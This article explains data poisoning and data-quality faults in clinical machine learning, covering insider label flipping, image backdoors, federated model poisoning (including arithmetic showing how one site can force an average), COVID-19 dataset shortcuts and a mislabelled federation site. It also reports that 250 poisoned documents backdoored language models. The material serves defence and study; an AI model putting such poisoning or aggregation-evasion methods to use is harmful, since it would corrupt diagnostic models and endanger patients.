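# Data poisoning in machine learning across hospitals and diagnostic centres, and the role of data verification

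## How clinical models are trained across sites and how bad data gets in

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine learning model learns. The model is a program whose answers depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the model's answers come close to the labels, which are the answers supplied with a collection of examples. In medicine, the examples are X-rays, tissue slides, laboratory results or written notes, and the labels are diagnoses, tumour outlines or outcomes such as survival.

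One hospital rarely has enough cases to train a good model, especially for an uncommon disease, so developers use data from many hospitals, clinics, laboratories and diagnostic centres. No single party can then inspect all the training data.

Bad samples differ by cause. A mislabelled sample is a genuine record or image that someone has given the wrong diagnosis, outline or outcome by mistake. A corrupted sample, such as an image with missing pixels, has been damaged by a technical fault. A poisoned sample is one that someone has added or changed on purpose. Poisoning that only replaces correct labels with wrong ones, such as "benign" for "malignant", is usually called label flipping. These types of bad sample can look identical in a file. For example, an X-ray of a lung cancer may be labelled "normal" by mistake or on purpose, and the model learns the same thing from it either way.

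### One chest X-ray, from scanner to training set

A radiology technician selects the patient from a worklist at the scanner. *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, a white paper from the professional societies HIMSS and SIIM, says the worklist supplies the patient's name, record number, date of birth, sex and procedure, and that the technician finds the entry by searching, scanning a barcode or choosing it directly. If the technician selects the wrong entry, the image is filed under another patient, whose diagnosis may later become the image's label. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* (Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida, 2024) cites an average misfiling rate of 0.075% for radiographs at one hospital and a near-miss rate of 0.002% from another study. In a training set of 100,000 images, these rates would come to 75 misfilings and 2 near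 misses, but the difference means little because the rates measure different things. A technician could also deliberately misfile an image at the same console.

Scanners save images in DICOM, the standard format for medical imaging, and each file has a header. According to *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard*, the header records the patient's identity, the time and place of the examination, the body part examined, the machine and settings used, and how to display the pixels. Some of this information is unreliable from the start. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (2025) traces inaccurate body-region entries to staff's frequent use of preset examination protocols that imply a body region.

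The image then goes to the hospital's archive. Header errors seldom trouble a doctor who is looking at the picture, which is probably why they go uncorrected there. They cause problems when archives are combined, as *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, warned. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found such problems in images from 39 centres in seven countries. The header field they examined gave the projection (whether the X-ray shows the chest from the front or the side) for only 12,580 of 22,274 images, or 56.5%. Relying on that field would have mislabelled 364 side views as frontal. Even a curated public collection needs this kind of cleaning. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest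 radiographs with free-text reports*, removed a small number of pelvic and abdominal films that had come in as chest X-rays. Anyone with permission to edit the archive can introduce the same faults deliberately.

The diagnosis is recorded separately from the image. A radiologist writes a report, and later a research coordinator, a data analyst or a piece of software turns that report into a label, or a specialist rereads the image. Selby and colleagues relied on one radiologist in training, with an experienced supervisor, for their quality-control tool because the features were unambiguous, but diagnoses are often ambiguous. A label can be wrong because the reader misjudged the image, the analyst misread the report, or one of them deliberately entered something false.

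Before training, an analyst strips names, crops and resizes images, and discards unusable ones. This step guards against shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a text marker or the patient's position instead of the disease, but it can also damage images. The tool that Selby and colleagues built removed text cleanly from most images, but in 0.47% of them it misclassified jewellery or metal in clothing as an annotation and painted over something inside the lungs.

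None of these entry points requires a hacker. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a January 2026 threat analysis by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, health record keepers, data analysts and research coordinators as insiders whose ordinary work gives them enough access. In the analysis, the insider can alter only the data, not the model's code or the training computers.

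### What bad samples do to a model

The effect of a poisoned sample depends on the attacker's goal. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes between attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, attacks that cause errors on chosen cases, and backdoors.

A general loss of accuracy is the crudest effect of poisoning and the easiest to notice, because it normally shows up in routine performance figures. Label flipping may have to affect a large share of the training data to cause it. Errors on chosen cases are harder to catch. If a model that used to be right about a certain group of patients now gets half of them wrong, and the group makes up 2% of everyone tested, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, which could be mistaken for random variation.

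A model with a backdoor has learned to give a particular wrong answer only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs is largely unchanged, so a test set without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Honest mistakes can lower accuracy or spoil results for one group of patients, just as an attack can. They can even produce something like a backdoor. When Selby and colleagues trained a model to recognise frontal views on X-rays that still had their text markings, its accuracy dropped on images without the text, although nobody had planted the markings as a trigger. The example helps explain a finding described by NIST, that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

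Unlike poisoning, an evasion attack takes place when the model is in use. The attacker alters a new scan so that the model misreads it, even though the model and its training data are sound. Cleaning the training set therefore does not prevent evasion. A backdoor attack involves both training and use, since someone must teach the model to associate a trigger with a particular output and later present that trigger.

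### Pooled training and federated learning

In pooled training, sites copy their data into one place and a developer trains a model on all of it. The developer can open any image, search for duplicates across sites and send a doubtful case to a second radiologist. The obstacle is getting permission to copy the data. Yoo, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning*, write that interest in an alternative to pooling comes from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restrict the use of medical records especially tightly.

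That alternative is federated learning, in which the data stay put and the model travels. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with mobile phones in mind. Training goes in rounds. A coordinating server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains it for a while on its own data, and each sends back the changed parameters. The server then combines them by a weighted average, a rule that goes by the name of federated averaging:

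wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ denotes the shared model's parameters at the start of round t, and Δₖ is the update from site k, meaning its locally trained parameters minus wₜ. Site k has nₖ samples and n is the total across all sites in the round, so each update is weighted by its site's share of the samples. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of whole models, which is equivalent because the weights nₖ/n add up to 1.

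Federated averaging gives every site the same starting parameters in each round because the starting point affects whether averaging the trained models produces a useful one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two neural networks, each trained on its own 600 images of handwritten digits. The average was bad when the networks started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full set of digits than either network when they started from the same ones.

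Federated learning protects privacy by keeping images off the central server, but this also prevents the developer from inspecting them. McMahan and colleagues placed participants that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. They also considered it an advantage that the server does not need to know which participant sent an update. Anonymous updates are fine for phone keyboards, but they make it harder to trace a fault to a particular hospital.

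Federated learning also adds an entry point that pooled training lacks. Besides feeding bad samples into local training, a dishonest site can edit its model update before sending it. NIST calls this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, and the attacker does not need to produce convincing images. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 14 platforms and simulators from industry and universities, and for 11 of them they found no security guarantee against poisoning.

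### What averaging dilutes and what it does not

Take three sites with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients and one sample per patient. Their weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Follow a single parameter, and suppose that honest training at every site would raise it by 1, so that the average is 1.00. Now the smallest site has bad labels and sends −2:

0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85

The parameter still moves in the right direction, but not as far. In the next round, the two honest sites start from the slightly wrong model, and their training corrects part of the error. This dilution works quite well against ordinary mistakes from a small site.

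When hospitals train a shared model by averaging their updates, weighted by patient count, bad data from one large site can outweigh good data from the rest. For example, if a site with 8,000 of the 10,000 patients sends an update of −2 and the other sites send 1, the weighted average is −1.40, which moves the shared model in the wrong direction.

Dilution also works only if the bad update is of ordinary size. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single participant can force any result it likes under any fixed weighted average. The participant subtracts the others' weighted contribution from the result it wants, then divides by its own weight. For the smallest site to bring the average to −1.00, it must send (−1.00 − 0.95) / 0.05, which is −39. Its low weight of 0.05 only means that it must send a larger value. The theorem assumes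 that the attacker knows the other updates, which Chen and colleagues regard as impractical because a malicious participant would have to wait for the slowest honest one. In this example, however, a rough guess would be enough. If the honest updates were 0.9 instead of 1, sending −39 would still give an average of about −1.10. The better objection is that −39 stands out next to two values of 1, so a server that examines individual updates can reject it, though plain averaging doesn't include this check.

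If the server doesn't check the sample counts that sites report, a site can increase its weight by overstating its count. If the smallest site reported 9,500 patients instead of 500, its weight would rise to 0.50, and its value of −2 would bring the average down to −0.50.

For some faults, the honest sites have little or no data that would correct the model. If the 500-patient site is the only one that treats a certain rare tumour, the data from the 9,500 patients elsewhere include no correct examples of it, so almost nothing offsets the site's errors about that tumour. The same is true of a backdoor, because honest sites hold few or no images with the trigger and so have little data that would remove the association during training.

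Abtahi and colleagues argue that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training set. On their reading of the research, about 200 to 400 poisoned images can implant a backdoor in an image model, whether the training set holds 10,000 images or a million. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a study of language models by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough, and larger models trained on far more clean data were no safer.

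That seriously weakens the idea that large datasets are protected by their size, at least against backdoors. It is less clear how far this applies to hospitals, because the image results come from laboratory benchmarks, many of them collections of everyday photographs. A random check is also more likely to include poisoned images if it is done at the site that supplied them. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 sites, each with 20,000 images, supplies 250 poisoned images. These make up 0.025% of the whole dataset but 1.25% of that site's images. A random check of 100 images would include a poisoned one about 2.5% of the time across the whole dataset and about 72% of the time at that site, though the person checking might not recognise it. At the 500-patient site in the earlier example, 250 samples would be half the data.

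Chen and colleagues, by contrast, re-ran well-known attacks under more realistic conditions and found that several became much less effective or reduced ordinary accuracy enough to be noticed. This is partly because attackers in earlier studies took part in every round. If 10 of 100 participants are chosen at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of them are chosen in a given round. But these experiments concern phones and similar devices. A hospital federation may have only a handful of members, all of which train in every round, so a compromised site would always take part.

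### Honest differences between sites

The −2 in the example could come from heterogeneity, meaning ordinary differences between sites in their patients, equipment, disease rates and labelling habits, rather than from a fault. An update from an honest but unusual hospital can look much like one from a dishonest hospital.

Yoo and colleagues sort these differences into five kinds. Measurements vary between people, even two people who exercise for the same time with the same model of smartwatch. Diseases vary by place, so frostbite is rare at hospitals in warm regions. Hospitals buy scanners from different manufacturers, so the same condition produces different images. Similar images can carry different labels, as with COVID-19 and other pneumonias, whose lung damage is hard to tell apart. One hospital may also have five times as many patients as another.

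Such differences cause problems even when every site is honest. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews how uneven labels, small local datasets and shifts between populations lead sites to send conflicting updates, which slows training or makes it unstable. These differences also make defence harder, because any rule strict enough to exclude every unusual update will also exclude honest updates from places such as a cancer centre, a children's hospital or a clinic with an old scanner. Their patients then count for less in the model.

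### Four kinds of defence

The lung cancer X-ray with the label "normal" is a useful test of the available defences, because each kind inspects something different.

Preprocessing checks a file's format and plausibility, including whether it opens, whether it shows a chest and whether the projection is right. The mislabelled cancer X-ray passes because the image itself is sound. Preprocessing also misses faults it is meant to catch. In testing, the quality score in the pipeline by Selby and colleagues caught only 34.0% of poor images, mostly because it missed scratches and lost pixels. It caught all the other poor images.

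Outlier filtering removes samples that look unusual by some numerical score. It might catch the X-ray if the image closely resembles others labelled "cancer". It relies on poisoned samples being different from normal ones, and according to NIST it works better when poisoned samples make up a fairly large part of the data than when an attacker uses a few inconspicuous ones. Rare but correct cases can also look unusual, so the filter may remove them too.

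In robust aggregation, the server replaces the plain average of the sites' updates with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. One such rule is the median, which is 1 for the updates 1, 1 and −39. The server has no access to the X-rays, so it cannot check the labels against them, and one wrong label among thousands barely changes a site's update. NIST warns that a determined attacker can also shape an update to stay within the rule's limits.

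Data verification covers whether a sample is correct, where it came from and whether anyone has changed it, and each needs a separate check. A second radiologist or a biopsy result can show that an X-ray's label is wrong. A digital signature can show that the file is the same one the hospital signed, but not whether the diagnosis in it is correct.

Software can help check whether an image belongs to the patient named in its header. Ueda and colleagues trained a model to match the overview image from a new CT scan with earlier images from the same person. Among 4,808 patients, it ranked the right one first in 92.9% of cases when both scans came from the same manufacturer's machines, and in 85.9% when the manufacturers differed. That is accurate enough to flag suspicious files for a person to review, but because misfiling is rare, the model is far too error-prone to correct records unattended.

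### Whether anyone has poisoned a clinical model

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios, including a poisoned pathology model in a federation and tampering with organ transplant records. They call them "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They rate their confidence as medium for five, meaning that similar studies in related fields support the scenario, and low for three. One of the low-rated scenarios involves staged patient visits that an AI note-taker writes into health records. It is also described as "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident" in an interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026), where several of the researchers work.

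NIST lists real cases of poisoning outside medicine. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, there were mass attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit. A clinical model is open to the same kind of attack after release if a hospital regularly retrains it on new records, but not if its training set is fixed.

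No public report of a deliberately poisoned clinical training set seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The healthcare AI incidents reported in the news that year involved exposed data. TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals* covers a January phishing attack on a vendor, and CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* covers an employee's upload of a spreadsheet with details of more than 3,100 patients to an unapproved AI tool. Neither report mentions changes to training data.

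This absence is only weak evidence of safety. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a poisoning attack would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and longer in a federation, though this is expert judgement, not measurement. Wrong labels are usually accidental, so a hospital that found a cancer labelled "normal" would usually assume it was a mistake.

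## Pooled COVID-19 chest images with duplicates and unclear origins

A training set can be badly flawed without an attacker, and some of the clearest evidence comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers wanted thousands of X-rays and CT scans of the new disease, but few were available, so many developers merged whatever images they could find online. The diagnostic models they trained on these images scored close to perfect, but most of those scores gave no evidence that a model could recognise COVID-19.

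### Where the images came from

A typical project took its COVID-19 images from one place and its comparison images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built two such mixtures from four public collections:

| Mixture | Collection | Origin | COVID-19 label | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GitHub-COVID | Figures in scientific papers, assorted web pages | Positive | 408 | 262 |
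| First | ChestX-ray14 | One US hospital | Negative | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| Second | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | Positive | 1,596 | 1,015 |
| Second | PadChest | One hospital in Valencia | Negative | 96,270 | 63,939 |

The first mixture resembles the data used to train the most popular early models. The second is tidier because both halves come from one region and the same research team published them.

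Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) warn in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a review published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021, that anyone could upload images to many of the public COVID-19 collections, with no guarantee that the patients had the disease. Images taken from papers also tend to show unusual or severe cases, because those are the cases doctors write up.

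People then merged these collections and released the results under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The maker of one such dataset combined several collections without noticing that one already contained another. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on a second may therefore be testing on the training images. One paper in the review reported a test on independent data, but the "independent" collection included both collections used for training.

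### 2,212 studies and no usable model

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning on chest images to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212. Screening titles and abstracts left 415, reading the full texts left 319, and a quality check left 61. The quality check concerned documentation, so a sound study could fail if it didn't explain how the developers had prepared their images. None of the 61 described a model fit for clinical use.

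Sixteen of the 61 studies used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays as a control group, often without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old. A model that compares these children with adult COVID-19 patients can score well by telling children from adults. Every label in such a training set may be correct, and relabelling would not fix the poor choice of control group.

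Testing was weak too. In 47 of the 61 studies, the developers tested only on data from the same source as the training data.

### Models that recognised the collection

DeGrave and colleagues trained a neural network on the first mixture, then tested it on held-out images from that mixture and on images from the second. It did very well on the first test but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. "Half" presumably refers to the margin above guessing, because the researchers still say the model had some ability to detect the disease.

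The researchers had expected the Spanish mixture to be safer, but models trained on it also performed well on held-out images from the same mixture and poorly on images from elsewhere.

The two mixtures' different definitions of COVID-19 did not fully explain the gap. Images from papers usually show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the X-ray looks normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler models did no better.

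The researchers then edited the images. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between collections. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the odds of COVID-19 that the model gave the negative patient rose about a millionfold, while the positive patient's fell by a factor of nearly 300. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

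Roberts and colleagues describe a more extreme test, in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images. A model still identified which collection an image came from with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and "diagnosed" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

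These models probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave judged their clinical use to be "rare or nonexistent" in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### How merging produces the error

In the first mixture, every positive image comes from GitHub-COVID and every negative one from ChestX-ray14. The two collections differ in their side markers, the brightness of the image borders and patient positioning. During training, a model can reduce its errors just as well by recognising the collection as by recognising the disease. Recognising the collection is probably easier, because markers vary less between patients than signs of disease do.

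In the training set, the collection an image comes from always predicts its label, so training never corrects the shortcut. The images the developer sets aside for testing come from the same two collections, so the shortcut works on them too and the model's score is excellent. The error appears only when the model is used on X-rays from a hospital where the markers are unrelated to COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues call this situation "worst-case confounding". It makes a popular group of repair methods fail, those that train a model to ignore where an image came from, because when source and diagnosis match perfectly, a model that ignores the source must also ignore the diagnosis.

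Testing a model at another hospital helps, but it can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Roberts and colleagues give the example of patients who are too sick to stand for the usual X-ray from behind, so staff X-ray them from the front. A model that associates the front view with severe disease could do well at many hospitals without using any information from the lungs.

Better curation seems to remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, whose positive images are in the Spanish mixture. So a collection can be free of those two cues and still cause problems when combined with images from elsewhere.

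### Searching for copies

The easiest way to check for duplicates is to compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and look for files with the same hash. This finds only exact copies. *LENS-GRF* (2026), a study of acne photographs, cautions that recropped pictures have different hashes. Saving a picture in another format also changes its hash.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited public collections of brain MRI scans used to train tumour detectors. In the most widely used one, Nickparvar, none of the 1,600 test images was an exact copy of a training image, but 460 (28.8%) were near-copies, which a check for exact copies would miss. The researchers found these by shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels, evening out brightness and contrast, and measuring how closely each pair of images matched.

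The method has to suit the images. A common alternative, the perceptual hash, gives similar pictures similar codes. On a set of children's chest X-rays with no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images, because all chest X-rays look roughly alike. (This was the same children's collection that had served as a control group in the COVID-19 studies.)

Frankenstein datasets are also still in use. Vangala and colleagues found 82.9% of SARTAJ, a second brain collection, inside Nickparvar. Nickparvar's documentation lists SARTAJ as a source, yet developers use the two as if they were independent.

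Surprisingly, removing the 460 near-copies from the test set did not lower the models' scores. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis, rose by 0.009 on average. Other shortcuts may have already made the task so easy that memorising individual images did not help. A developer who removed the duplicates and saw a steady score could easily mistake the collection for a sound one.

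### Keeping each patient in one set

Different scans of one person can make a test unreliable, even though they are not duplicates. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, cite an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues gave brain scans random labels, leaving nothing about disease to learn. Test accuracy exceeded 93% when slices from one person's scan could fall in both the training and test sets, but was about 50%, the same as guessing, when each person was in only one set.

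The remedy is to divide the data by patient instead of by image. Many public collections can't be divided this way because they leave out patient identifiers. Vangala and colleagues recovered some identifiers by matching Nickparvar images to an older release that included them. Of the 201 test images they could trace, 95.5% came from patients who were also in the training set.

When no patient identifiers remain, software can sometimes detect that two images show the same person. The network in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* did this for pairs of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.976 on images from the GitHub COVID-19 collection, which was not used to train it.

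In pooled data, one person may also have a different identifier in each study. Li and colleagues searched 95,129 brain scans from 21 datasets for people with more than one identifier. Their software flagged 9,802 pairs of scans as possible matches, and a reviewer accepted about half. The accepted pairs linked 6.4% of all recorded identifiers to at least one other. Most of the links were between datasets, where a split by recorded identifier would have missed them.

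The exact figure is uncertain. The reviewer spent 4.5 hours checking the pairs, less than two seconds on each, and a stricter reviewer at another institution accepted only 9% of the pairs proposed there. The search seems thorough, because it found all 54 duplicate pairs already known from genetic data.

Splitting the data by patient does not prevent a model from using shortcuts based on an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues kept each patient's X-rays in the same split, but their models still learned to recognise which collection an image came from.

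### Headers, units and ranges

A range check for adult ages would have caught the children in the COVID-19 studies if the files had included ages. But most of the public COVID-19 images were compressed pictures without DICOM headers, which can record a patient's age, so the developer would have had to look up the collection's original description to learn that it contained children.

Pixel values need checking too. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels and a 16-bit image has 65,536, so a value of 200 can be nearly white in the first and nearly black in the second. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) found two 16-bit images among the 5,202 in a Chinese mammography collection. An earlier check on a small sample had missed them. Software can read every header in a collection, so there is little reason to sample.

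In a Saudi mammography collection, Toufah and colleagues found that no image with a suspicious finding had the same dimensions as any normal image. In the public copy, a simple model given only the dimensions separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.979. They suspect that the groups were exported or cropped differently.

Resizing all images before training, as developers normally do, did not solve the problem. With every image at 224 by 224 pixels, a few measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847. Header checks therefore need to come before resizing, because resizing removes the obvious sign of the fault but leaves much of it in place.

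In the Nickparvar brain collection, a model given only file properties, such as dimensions and file size, distinguished scans with tumours from those without with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. A standard neural network given the scans themselves reached 0.967. The network had no access to file properties, so this doesn't prove that it relied on a shortcut, but its score is little evidence that it recognises tumours.

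As with the lung cancer X-ray labelled "normal", none of these checks can detect a wrong diagnosis.

### Counting labels by source

A table of diagnoses by collection was the most useful check for the COVID-19 mixtures, and one of the simplest. It would show that 100% of the GitHub-COVID images and 0% of the ChestX-ray14 images were positive, and a developer who saw this should not have continued with the mixture.

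The Chinese mammography collection, which its creators describe in two parts, has a milder version of the same fault. By Toufah and colleagues' count, 50.9% of the breasts in the first part and 98.4% in the second have cancer, so knowing only which part a breast's images are in predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.775.

Using only the first part may not solve the problem. That part passed the planned checks on image size and texture, but the researchers then found that patients' serial numbers predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.993, because the records run in long blocks of a single diagnosis. The images don't show the serial numbers, but a model might detect a change of scanner or settings between blocks. Nobody has tested whether there was one.

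The count works only if someone recorded the source in enough detail. Cryptographic records of origin can protect that information but can't recover it if nobody wrote it down. An uneven count can also reflect real differences between patients rather than a fault in the files. In the same collection, age alone predicted cancer with an AUC of about 0.67, and a cancer centre will have more tumours than a general hospital.

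A model can learn to identify which source an image came from even when every source has the same mix of diagnoses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model that could distinguish four large X-ray collections almost perfectly. This does no harm until the mix of diagnoses differs between sources, for instance because someone adds a batch of positive cases from one hospital.

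Some collections did well in these audits. Three of the six mammography collections passed, though Toufah and colleagues ran only one or two checks on each. In the second repository that used Li and colleagues' software, fewer than 0.1% of the scans were exact duplicates.

### Reading a sample again

The only way to catch a wrong diagnosis is to check the diagnosis again. Most large chest X-ray collections get their labels from software that extracts them from radiologists' reports, and the software makes mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan show an example in which the software labelled a report as pneumonia even though the radiologist had found nothing "to suggest pneumonia".

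A label can also be wrong when the software has read the report correctly. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reread 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR and found an enlarged heart in 1,080. The collection's labels included this finding for only 14 of those. In about 95% of the missed cases, the original report did not record whether the heart was enlarged, perhaps because the doctor was answering a more urgent question.

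The study also found enlarged hearts in nearly half of the X-rays labelled "No Finding". That figure isn't representative of the whole collection, because the researchers matched equal numbers of X-rays with and without the condition.

Rereading is slow, so developers usually check a sample, and a small sample can miss rare errors. Software that looks for suspicious labels is faster, but it learns from the labels it is supposed to check, so it also learns any mistake that is common in them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, such software found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels that human reviewers found. The human review took seven people about two years.

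Even an expert rereading of the X-rays would have done little to verify the COVID-19 labels, because an X-ray alone can't confirm or exclude the disease. The labels have to be checked against laboratory results, though a negative test doesn't rule the disease out. For many of the public images, developers couldn't find out whether the patient had ever tested positive.

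## Wrong tumour outlines at one hospital in a 71-site federation

In federated learning, the images stay at each site, so the coordinators have to notice labelling faults without seeing any scans. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) study, one hospital's tumour outlines were wrong, and the coordinators found out only after training ended.

### Training on 6,314 patients

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The disease affects about 3 people in 100,000, so no single hospital has many cases. The study covered 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. The researchers first trained a starting model on a public collection of scans from 231 of these patients, at 16 sites. Another 49 sites, with 5,493 patients, joined the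 federated training. The last six sites, with 590 patients, were used only for testing.

The model had to outline three regions, each inside the next. The enhancing tumour is the part that brightens after contrast dye is injected. The tumour core is the enhancing tumour plus dead tissue, and is what surgeons try to remove. The whole tumour is the core plus the swollen or invaded tissue around it, which matters for radiotherapy.

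Every site prepared its scans with the same software, which converted DICOM files to a format without patient details, aligned each brain to a standard atlas at 1 mm resolution, and removed the skull and other tissue outside the brain. The software could also draft tumour outlines with three existing models and merge the drafts. Neuroradiology experts at each site then had to correct the draft by hand, following a written protocol with example pictures and a list of common errors.

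In each round, every site trained the model for one pass over its own data, and the server combined the results by federated averaging. The researchers stopped after 73 rounds, having seen no meaningful change since round 42. Each site held out the data from a fifth of its patients to evaluate the model.

The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume of one + volume of the other)

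The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. If the model and the expert each mark 100 small cubes of tissue and 80 of those cubes are the same, the score is (2 × 80)/(100 + 100), or 0.80.

On the held-out patients, the starting model averaged 0.63 for the enhancing tumour, 0.62 for the core and 0.75 for the whole tumour. Federated training improved these scores by 27%, 33% and 16%. (The paper's abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour.) At the six test sites, the gains were 15%, 27% and 16%.

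A preliminary model trained with 2,471 patients did about as well on outside data as the final one, with no statistically significant difference, so most of the benefit came early. Pati and colleagues point out that the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between human experts.

### How the wrong outlines came to light

The federation ran on the software described in *OpenFL* (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, 2022). Along with its update, each site sends the server a few summary figures, such as the model's accuracy and the number of local cases, so the coordinators had only these figures to judge by.

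The coordinators watched the global validation score, the average over all sites. Some faults were large enough to lower it, and the coordinators could then trace and correct them, which meant interrupting the training. Subtler faults did not show in the global score. The researchers looked for sites with unusually low local scores only after the last round, and found Site 48 that way.

Site 48 had 46 patients, about 0.8% of those in the training federation. If the model scored zero there and 0.80 everywhere else, the global score would fall only to about 0.794, which nobody would notice.

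The researchers compared Site 48 with the federation by pairing its average score in each round with the average over all sites in that round. They then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to fall in one direction. For each of the three regions, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance was below 3 × 10⁻¹².

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test treats the training rounds as independent. A fifth of 46 patients is about nine, so the test compares scores for the same nine or so people in every round, and each round's model is only a slightly changed version of the previous one. The test does show that the gap persisted throughout training, but not why. Finding the reason required looking at images, and a small sample that Site 48 shared did contain wrong outlines.

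The patients held out for scoring probably had wrong outlines too. If so, the low score doesn't show that the model did badly at Site 48, because a correct tumour outline will score poorly against a wrong one.

### What a low local score can mean

A low score can come from bad labels, unusual patients or scans, or a model that isn't good enough. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common bad labels are. It reports on a competition for tumour-outlining models at hospitals from the same federation. Afterwards, one organiser inspected the outlines for 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and images that the software had aligned badly. In 43 cases, someone had marked blood as enhancing tumour. The errors were spread over many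 hospitals, with a median of five per site, so Site 48 was probably not the only one with a problem.

Zenk and colleagues then sorted the cases by how well each outline agreed with that of a leading model. The lowest-scoring fifth contained 54.4% of the errors, or about 68 errors in 240 cases. Reviewing only that fifth would therefore find more than half the errors. But some 70% of the low-scoring cases had no major labelling error, and 57 errors were in cases with better scores.

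Some low scores clearly came from errors by the top-ranked model, which marked tissue changes from another disease as swelling around the tumour and missed small spots of tumour separate from the main mass.

Other scores are low because the task is hard. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* (Helland, Bouget and colleagues, 2026) gives typical Dice scores of 0.50 to 0.60 for scans taken just after surgery, compared with more than 0.90 for scans taken before it, because the remaining tumour is small and fragmented. A hospital that contributed mainly post-operative scans of this kind could label them carefully and still have low scores like Site 48's.

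The shared model can also work better for some hospitals than others. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a three-site federation in which extra rounds of training raised the score at some sites and lowered it at others. The researchers suspect that the model drifted or became fitted to the dominant patterns in the data.

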